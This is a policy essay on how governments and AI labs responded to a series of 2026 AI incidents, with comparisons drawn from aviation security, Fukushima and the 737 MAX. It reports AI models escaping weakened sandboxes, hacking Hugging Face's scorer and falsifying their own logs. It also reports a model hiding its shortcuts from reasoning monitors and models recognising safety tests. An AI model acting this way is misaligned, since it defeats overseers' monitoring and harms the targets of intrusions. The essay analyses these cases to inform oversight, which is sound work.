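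Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a filter that blocks escape attempts and, in tests, also ends the task and alerts a person. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, and to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which was false in the July incidents.

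Some changes that seem to be responses to an incident began before it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported the pauses alongside Anthropic's move of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which could reasonably suggest that the July break-ins had prompted both. Anthropic had begun moving people in April, because it thought its defenses were falling behind its models, and most teams had met their goals by early summer. That April it also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Despite these months of preparation, by its own account it had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran, and the break-ins drew its attention to them.

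OpenAI also denied that its changes were simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There was a second cause, because on August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, its next model, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. But a company has reason to deny that it is only reacting to an incident, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how long it would have paused for the break-in alone.

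The pauses gave engineers time to make specific repairs but were much too short to settle whether larger models would behave as intended. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem was more widespread and long-term than they first thought, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra by September 9.

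### The October reporting mandate

The White House responded more slowly to the break-ins than to Amazon's report. In July an official said that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). In August the administration showed companies its new framework for overseeing advanced models. Sources told Axios that the framework contained no process for reporting incidents publicly (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

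On October 9, Anthropic told the administration about improper uses of outside systems, including visa applications. The same day, the leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials responsible for advanced AI, announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that their statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

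The less severe incident led to the stronger response. Twenty visa applications that nobody processed led to a mandate, while an intrusion deep into a company's servers led to monitoring. The government may have cared more once its own systems were involved, which would fit Maor's theory. It may also have had a better reason. By October, officials had heard about a series of incidents, including some that companies had taken months to disclose, so the visa applications may have been only the last piece of evidence they needed.

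Late notice was a problem, but the mandate addresses only the smaller part of the delay. Claude filed the first visa application in May. Anthropic found out in late September and told the government about two weeks later. A duty to report immediately would have removed those two weeks, but not the four months or more when nobody knew. To shorten that earlier period, the government would have to require companies to search their records.

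The statement also left "incident" undefined. Companies were already investigating tens of thousands of cases in which a model had done something questionable. If they report all of them, officials will struggle to find the important ones, but if they choose which to report, the government will see only the cases each company thinks are important.

The missing penalties may matter less than they seem. In June the government had shown that it could take a company's best product off the market within a day, and a person familiar with the episode told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." But a company can't tell whether a late report will bring an angry phone call or another shutdown.

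The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, which gave it until mid-February to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders was to build the system through which companies would report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so companies were ordered to report before that system existed. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, but by early December the task force had told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

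### Congress from July to December

On July 23, the same day as the Kill Switch Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. This bill fits the causes of the summer's incidents better than the Kill Switch Act does, because audits could have caught the weak sandboxes and patchy monitoring behind them. It was not a reaction to the incidents either, since Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had covered an earlier draft on June 4. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the part of that draft on overseeing advanced AI.

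Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress, but passage was slower. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

That month a resignation did more than earlier warnings to get politicians talking. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, agreed and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the reaction was broader than after earlier statements by the companies' employees and drew in lawmakers who rarely spoke about AI. The beliefs of well-informed insiders are some evidence, but many researchers had said similar things before. Hubinger's sentence was shorter, more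 frightening and easier to repeat than a report on sandbox configuration.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed making AI companies liable for reckless design. Other Republicans on the panel mostly worried about falling behind China. Law professor Paul Ohm told senators that existing criminal law might not be enough, because some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human hackers in mind. The day before, AI executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values at the White House, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, who wanted more than "empty declarations".

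Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills on advanced AI as of December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None had become law by then. The count did not include the Kill Switch Act.

The proposals had become stricter, however. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, while none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The incidents, the researchers' warnings and the models' growing abilities probably all contributed to it. Attention had not faded after five months, though a simple reading of Downs might suggest it would. But new disclosures kept arriving throughout that time, so a few months without any would be a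 better test of the theory.

### Too strict or too weak?

The argument that the response was excessive rests mainly on the events of June. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. Some critics also think that people drew too broad a lesson from the events of July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues that the models were never completely out of control. People had trained them to find security weaknesses, set them a hacking test and removed safeguards that might have contained them. If that is right, the remedy is to hold those people responsible, and new powers over AI in general would be excessive.

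Critics on the other side can point out that by December, after months of break-ins at companies and government bodies, American AI companies faced no new federal law. They had signed a promise that was not legally binding and received a mandate that stated no penalties. Their pauses were brief, and the companies themselves decided when to end them.

Some of these critics would prefer no law for now to a weak one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could close the policy window. Legislators who have just passed an AI law may indeed feel that they have dealt with AI. But a modest law can also be strengthened later. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer began with limited cuts in harmful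 chemicals, but it provided for regular reviews, which allowed governments to tighten it repeatedly as the evidence and the substitutes improved. A weak AI law without such a provision would be much more likely to prevent stronger legislation, as Hashim fears.

The two sides mostly discuss different measures, and each has a good case about the ones it discusses. On the public evidence, the June controls were far too strict for a bypass that exposed nothing new. The federal response to the break-ins was weaker than the evidence justified, and the Kill Switch Act addressed a different problem. The powers the government had explain both responses more simply than a change from too much fear of AI in June to too little in July. Export controls let officials act by letter within a day, but only by restricting foreigners. Officials had no comparable power to inspect a company's test environment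 or make it search its logs, and no agency had the staff to do either. In 1986 the negotiators in Vienna similarly agreed on notification, for which they already had guidelines.

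## What badly calibrated responses cost, including security theater

An over-reaction wastes money and can also lead to deaths, because people who avoid one danger often expose themselves to another. These deaths are hard to notice, since each one looks like an ordinary car crash or heart attack, so researchers have to estimate them by comparing total deaths with the number otherwise expected. The best evidence comes from aviation and nuclear power.

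### Road deaths after September 11

In the last three months of 2001, Americans flew 12% to 20% fewer miles than in the same months of 2000. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) tested whether some of them had driven instead and died on the road. The table shows how much driving increased in each period from a year earlier.

| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
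| January to August 2001 | 0.9% | 1% |
| October to December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

At first, driving grew fastest on rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The extra growth ended after about a year. Fatal crashes followed the same pattern, exceeding the 1996 to 2000 average in every month from October 2001 to September 2002. After allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes and about 1,595 extra deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. He acknowledged that a study of this kind can't rule out every other explanation.

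Critics thought the evidence was too weak. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* objects that the design of an earlier version of the study could not test the idea. National totals can't show that the people who stopped flying were the ones who drove more. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2009 reanalysis by Su and colleagues, who pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970. By that standard, the growth in late 2001 was normal. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in traffic deaths only in the Northeast, where driving had not clearly increased but citations for driving drunk or drugged had. They blamed stress from the attacks, not a switch from planes to cars.

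Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered with data from each state in *9/11, Act II*. According to Ayton and colleagues' account of the paper, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant in the last quarter of 2001, compared with the usual 9.9 miles. Driving rose most in states with many highways or cars per person, and traffic deaths rose where driving did. Proximity to New York mattered much less. This is good evidence that some people switched to driving, though stress may also have caused some of the deaths in the Northeast. The death toll is much less certain. Published estimates for the last three months of 2001 alone range from no clear national increase to about 1,000 extra deaths.

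The harm done by avoiding a danger depends on what people do instead. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell. After the 2005 bombings in London, Ayton and colleagues found that people made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed, an increase of 15.4%. Car casualties did not rise, probably because few people drive to work in central London.

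### The price of screening bags

The extra road deaths after September 11 came mostly from people's own fear, so they aren't evidence of the harm a safety rule does. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) studied such a rule directly, Congress's requirement that American airports screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002. Airports started at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had begun with those that hadn't. They also looked at passengers changing planes at the same airports, whose bags had already been screened elsewhere.

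Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. For short trips from those busy airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the drop was about 16%. A general fall in demand at those airports is unlikely to explain the drop, because the number of connecting passengers didn't change. Changes in fares or schedules didn't explain it either.

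In separate work, Blalock and colleagues estimated that every million fewer airline boardings led to 15 more road deaths. They calculated that screening deterred about 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, averaging 2.7 boardings each, and so led to about 129 deaths. If that is right, the screening had to prevent the loss of an airliner with about 130 people on board every three months to offset those deaths. But the ratio of 15 deaths per million comes from their research on the attacks, and people who are afraid to fly may be more willing to drive than people who dislike queues.

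The estimate has since grown as others repeated it. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay that cites a study for a figure of 500 or more road deaths a year due to airport security. That looks like the quarterly figure multiplied by four. But Blalock and colleagues had warned that they could not measure the effect beyond early 2003, and they expected passengers to return as airports improved their equipment.

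Much of the burden came from how airports screened the bags. Most made passengers carry their luggage to a separate machine, but by the end of 2003 seven had installed scanners behind the check-in desk, which took none of the passengers' time. A rule that is too burdensome in its first version can therefore be worth keeping in a later one.

### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The country had been getting about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power, and by May 2012 it had shut down all its reactors. To prevent blackouts, the government set regional targets for saving electricity and urged people to use fans, or at least set their air conditioners to 28°C. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

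*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different energy-saving targets. The targets depended largely on how much each region had relied on nuclear power, so they ranged from 15% in the Tokyo region in 2011 to none in Okinawa, which had no nuclear plants. Extreme heat killed more people where the targets were higher. The paper estimated that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year.

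Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied only the effect of the higher electricity prices that followed the shutdown. They found more deaths in winter but not in summer, and an early version of their paper estimated about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the cities they examined. He and Tanaka calculate that higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use. The rest came mostly from public appeals and social pressure, so a study of prices would miss most of the effect. That may explain why only He and Tanaka found deaths from heat, but the two estimates still differ widely, and the total is very uncertain.

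Not all of these deaths resulted from an over-reaction. The tsunami had wrecked some of the reactors, and inspecting the others before restarting them was sensible. The government might also have avoided many of the deaths without restarting any reactors, for example by telling elderly people to keep their air conditioners on.

Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity in 2011. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths due to air pollution. As Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*, they trained a machine learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced every hour if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the nuclear power, even after allowing for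 faster investment in renewable energy.

An earlier version of the study gave yearly figures of $12.2 billion in costs and more than 1,000 deaths, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 19,200 deaths from 2011 to 2023, or about 1,500 a year, and attributes almost all the replacement power to coal. These estimates depend heavily on which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, which nobody can observe.

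Whether the phase-out was an over-reaction also depends on how much risk it removed. Suppose a severe accident would cost €500 billion. If closing the reactors costs €3 billion a year, it breaks even by lowering the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.6 percentage points. At €8 billion a year, the reduction has to be 1.6 points. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed immediately had a combined chance of about 0.1% a year. The record is short and covers very different designs, but the true risk would have to be at least five times higher for the closures to break even on safety grounds. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to consider the phase-out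 worthwhile.

The calculation leaves out nuclear waste and doesn't settle how Germany should produce electricity in the long run. The researcher Mark Delucchi, quoted in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, said everyone already knew that coal probably costs society more than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power to have in a world without fossil fuels. Germans also had reasons for the policy that predated the accident. Their anti-nuclear movement dates from the 1970s, and Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81% supported the phase-out. But even a country that wants neither coal nor nuclear power has to decide which to close first, and on these estimates Germany chose the more expensive order. Deschenes suggests that the difference in visibility influenced people, since they can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't trace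 a particular death to a particular coal plant.

### The second 737 MAX crash

Under-reaction can also kill people. In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded on November 7 with a directive reminding pilots how to handle an unexpected dive. The directive did not mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019). An FAA risk analysis completed on December 3 forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software.

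The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, and the agency grounded the model three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal. Peter DeFazio, the chair of the House Transportation Committee, said, "I don't know why this airplane wasn't grounded after the analysis was done."

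One possible reason is that the analysis implied a fairly low short-term risk. Its 15 crashes were spread over some 4,800 planes and 30 to 45 years. At that rate, the 350 or so planes then in service had only about a 1% chance of a crash in the next four months. Suppose grounding them for that long would have cost $500 million. The second crash killed 157 people, a loss of about $1.6 billion if each life is worth $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of that loss is worth only $16 million, far less than the cost of grounding. Grounding would have been worth its cost only if the chance of a crash was above roughly 32%.

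The chance of another crash was probably much higher than 1%. The FAA's analysts had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would cope if the software failed, although a crew had just failed to. The model had also crashed once in roughly as much flying as the fleet would do over the next four months, so that record alone implied about one more crash in that period. A single crash is weak evidence, as the updating rule for rare incidents shows, and most airliners are extremely safe. But this model had new software that its designers had misjudged, so the long safety record of older planes should have counted for less. If the odds of another crash were even, grounding the fleet was worth about $800 million.

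The cheaper measures are easier to judge. Naming MCAS in the directive would have cost almost nothing, so it was worth doing even if the risk was only 1%. (Boeing described the software to airlines separately a few days later.)

In 2022 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended broad improvements to the FAA's method. Tarek Milleron, whose niece died in the second crash, called the recommendations "an absolutely humiliating assessment" and complained that the FAA had refused to discuss the data behind its 737 MAX analysis with the committee. The agency said it welcomed outside scrutiny, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

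### Measures that mainly reassure

Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures that cost money and do little except make people feel better. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes his example of guards who check photo IDs in office buildings. Nobody has explained how this makes the building safer, but a uniformed guard looks like security. Schneier says such measures arise because frightened people want something done that will make them feel safer, and their leaders want to provide it.

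Schneier has also defended some security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that gave newborn babies electronic bracelets that set off an alarm if anyone carried them out of the ward. The United States had about 233 infant abductions over 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, while about one American baby in 145 dies in infancy. But parents may fear abduction far more than its frequency justifies, and a cheap bracelet can bring their fear closer to the real risk.

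The same argument could apply to airports. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* explains that people who feel less safe than they are can make bad decisions, such as refusing to fly. If a visible check that did nothing to stop attacks had persuaded nervous Americans to fly rather than drive after September 11, it could have saved some of their lives.

Evidence from airports gives this defense little support. In a 2004 poll that Blalock and colleagues cite, 59% of respondents said they felt safer with federal screeners than with private ones. Yet putting federal employees in charge of passenger screening had no clear effect on how many people flew, and screening bags reduced the number. Any reassurance was too weak to outweigh the inconvenience. Reassurance can also backfire if the danger grows, because people who still feel safe will underestimate it. This is a bigger problem for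 AI than for hospital wards, since AI models change every few months.

### Testing airport security

Mueller and Stewart applied their cost-benefit test to several measures that followed September 11. In one calculation, they assumed that without extra security, an attack as deadly as September 11 would occur about once a decade, killing an average of 300 people a year. They then estimated how much two of the measures reduced this risk.

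| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.7% | 50 | $800,000 |
| Federal air marshals | $900 million | 1.7% | 5 | $180 million |

American regulators generally accepted safety rules that cost $1 million to $10 million per life saved. The cockpit doors easily met that standard, but the air marshals did not. This result depends on how much of the risk each measure removes, which nobody can measure directly. Marshals travel on only a small fraction of flights, and a hijacker must also get past the doors and the passengers. To meet the $10 million limit, marshals would have to remove 30% of the risk, about 18 times as much as Mueller and Stewart assumed. A defender of the program could argue that marshals also deter attackers, but would have to explain why they deter enough of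 them to reach 30%.

Mueller and Stewart calculated how many attacks a year would justify the cost of full-body scanners. They estimated that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year and remove 5% to 10% of the risk, and that a successful bombing would cause $2 billion to $50 billion in losses. At the midpoints of both ranges, the scanners break even if about 0.6 attacks a year from American airports, or one every 20 months, would succeed without them. The actual number of such attacks had been far lower.

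Air marshals and scanners probably stop some attacks, so they aren't pure theater. Visible measures aren't necessarily theater either. Cockpit doors, which passengers rarely think about, would be just as useful if airlines advertised them.

One way to tell protection from theater is to ask a measure's supporters which threat it addresses, how much they expect it to reduce that threat, and how they would find out if they were wrong. Supporters of the office ID check would have trouble with the first question, because a dangerous visitor may well have a valid ID. For airport checkpoints, the third question is the most revealing. The number of confiscated knives is weak evidence of how many weapons get through. Undercover tests provide much better evidence. In 2015, investigators carried fake bombs and weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Even that result doesn't prove the checkpoints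 were useless, because they may have deterred some attackers from trying.

These questions also apply to measures that are too strict or badly aimed. The Kill Switch Act does poorly on the first question because it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models fail the second because weaker models provided the same help.

### When an AI safeguard blocks the defenders

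After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's responders tried to use AI to analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards against misuse blocked them. These safeguards address a real threat, since criminals do use AI to write malicious code. But someone investigating an attack has to give the model the attacker's commands, and a filter that checks only the text may not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

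Suppose 100,000 people ask a model about malicious code in a month, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else will stop 99 attackers and about 5,000 legitimate users. It is worth having only if stopping an attacker prevents at least 50 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate user causes. That may be true on most days, when a blocked user loses a few minutes, but it is less likely when the user is investigating how an intruder got into a platform that other companies depend on.

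In this case, the filters that blocked the defenders could not affect the attacker, because the attacker was OpenAI's own models, running inside OpenAI with their safeguards reduced for the test. One incident can't show that the filters do more harm than good overall, since nobody sees the attacks they prevent. It does show that a developer should count how often its filters block defenders as well as how many attackers they stop, because counting only the attackers will always give it a reason to make the filters stricter.

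### When the warning signs disappear but the behavior doesn't

A measure can also make a model look safer by hiding evidence of bad behavior. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting credit for a task without doing it properly) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning partly to catch shortcuts, so a penalty for writing about them can teach the model to stop mentioning them.

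After the training, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training only by what the model wrote would have called it a great success. Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Google didn't intend this as a safety measure, and a single training run can't show how often the problem occurs. But a company could easily do the same deliberately. After an embarrassing incident, journalists may quote a model's reasoning about how to cheat, and the company will want to prevent more such quotes. Training the model not to write that reasoning would be quick and would visibly work. It would be worse than ordinary security theater, because it would also hide warning signs from the people watching for the next incident.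 To find out whether such training helps, the developer has to look for shortcuts in the model's actions and finished work, whether or not the model admits to them.

### A better score on a test the model recognizes

Anthropic's recent models have improved greatly on one test of the behavior behind the summer's break-ins. The company puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records how often it uses credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Unlike the office ID check, this measure has a stated threat and a number that could have shown failure.

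Stated suspicion of being tested appears more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior outside tests harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a separate British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

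In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and exactly like Mythos 5 whenever it doesn't. It would score 3.1% if it didn't suspect a test in about 8% of the scenarios. If it suspected tests as often as in the British test, it would score about 1.6%. The whole improvement could therefore come from recognizing tests, with no change in how the model acts when it doesn't suspect one.

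That is probably too pessimistic. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same while voicing suspicion less often, which suggests that training can reduce the behavior itself. Also, a model that mentions a test doesn't necessarily act differently because of it. In the replays of Mythos 5's worst break-in, noticing more signs of a real target hardly changed what the model did. Still, we can't conclude from the two scores that Mythos 5.2 is about 13 times safer than Mythos 5 in ordinary use.

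Anthropic could narrow the range by comparing scenarios in which the model's output mentions a possible test with those in which it doesn't, although a model may detect signs of a test that its output doesn't mention. Records of real use would be better evidence, provided that Anthropic states how many runs it searched. If the rate in real use also fell sharply from one model to the next, the sandbox scores would be much more credible.

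### What a six-week delay is for

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a model's training. He said the company wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

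In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. If the delay was meant to give society more time to prepare for such capabilities, it achieves very little, and a critic could reasonably call it theater.

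But Amodei gave a different purpose for the delay. Six weeks may be enough to fix weaknesses in the company's security or find faults in its training environments, which is easier before a new model is trained. Anthropic's shorter freeze on changes to those environments in April revealed many such faults. If the new delay leads to repairs on that scale, it could be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

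The forecast can't show whether the repairs will happen. To show that, Anthropic would have to say which weaknesses it means to fix by January and how it will check the repairs, and preferably let outsiders check them too. It should also say what it will do if the work isn't finished. If the company starts training on the planned date regardless of what its engineers have found, the delay will have protected people only to the extent that the repairs were done by then.

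## How to design rules that respond to incidents in proportion

Officials who wait for an incident before planning a response have to plan when they know least and are under the most pressure. They can do much of the work beforehand. They need a way to collect reports of near misses, investigators who don't assign blame, and a scale that rates events by the harm they could have caused. They also need triggers linked to planned responses, and end dates for emergency rules. Other fields have tried most of these measures, and each measure has a typical way of failing.

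### Collecting near misses and exposure

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after a misunderstanding with air traffic control and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

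The Aviation Safety Reporting System, founded in 1975, lets pilots and other aviation workers voluntarily report mistakes and close calls to NASA rather than to their regulator, the FAA. NASA removes their names, and the FAA mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists protection from license suspensions among the benefits of reporting. The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry in designing it.

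The main weakness of voluntary reporting is that it shows what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows what share of close calls people report. AI developers could do better, since they can log every run. A useful near-miss report would state how many similar runs took place and how many of them someone had checked for similar incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can ask for them later.

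Logs can't replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Copying the aviation system may be difficult. NASA also runs a version for American railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI version could also struggle to attract and keep members. AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical data, and their workers have almost no unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programs. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a few agreements could cover most of the riskiest testing.

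### Separating fact-finding from blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes but can't write safety rules or fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations, partly to get access to the findings, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a penalty say less.

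The NTSB can't make anyone follow its advice. In December 1996, a few months after TWA Flight 800 exploded, it urged the FAA to reduce flammable vapor in fuel tanks, which turned out to be the real problem. The FAA did not issue a general rule requiring this until 2008.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. The nearest thing so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports three findings that should affect the response:

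- The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less at stealing answers.
- By the test designers' own estimate, 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.
- Agents worked out how to falsify parts of their own logs. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

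If a developer knew only that its models had escaped, it would strengthen the sandbox. These findings suggest it should also remove impossible tasks and store its logs where agents can't alter them.

The investigation had serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions about events between June 26 and July 13. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach went or how well the company had investigated it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important was removed without disclosure. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

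The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to that. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and lets employees share confidential information.

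Both companies chose to let METR in, however, whereas the NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR thinks a full investigation should let outsiders run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behavior, which could take weeks or months. A law could guarantee that access after the worst incidents and leave it to others to decide who is to blame. California's attorney general has already opened a separate investigation into the OpenAI hack, according to Mission Local.

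### Rating events by the harm they could have caused

Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rates the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 to 5. An agency that looked only at actual harm would have classed the case as minor.

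Nuclear regulators avoid this mistake by scoring how close each event came to disaster. An AI regulator could similarly ask for every report of a serious incident to include estimates of the worst plausible loss and the chance that the event would have led to it.

The weakness is that both figures are partly guesses. Suppose one incident did $1 million of damage and had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, while another did $5 million of damage and could not have got worse. With potential harm weighted by its probability and added to actual damage, the first incident scores $11 million and deserves more attention. If the chance of disaster was really one in 10,000, it scores only $2 million and deserves less. Rerunning an incident, as Anthropic did with its break-ins, can narrow disagreements over these estimates, but only for outcomes that a test can safely reproduce.

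Scales that use words have problems too. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes five severity levels for losing control of an AI system. Level 4 differs from level 3 mainly in whether people could still reverse the situation, but signs of level 4 also include active concealment and real harm. The Hugging Face break-in involved falsified logs and a real victim, which suggests level 4, yet people regained control within days, which suggests level 3. A scale needs a rule for such conflicts before an incident happens, or people will choose the level that suits them.

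### Setting triggers and responses in advance

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated response. For example, international health rules require a country to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

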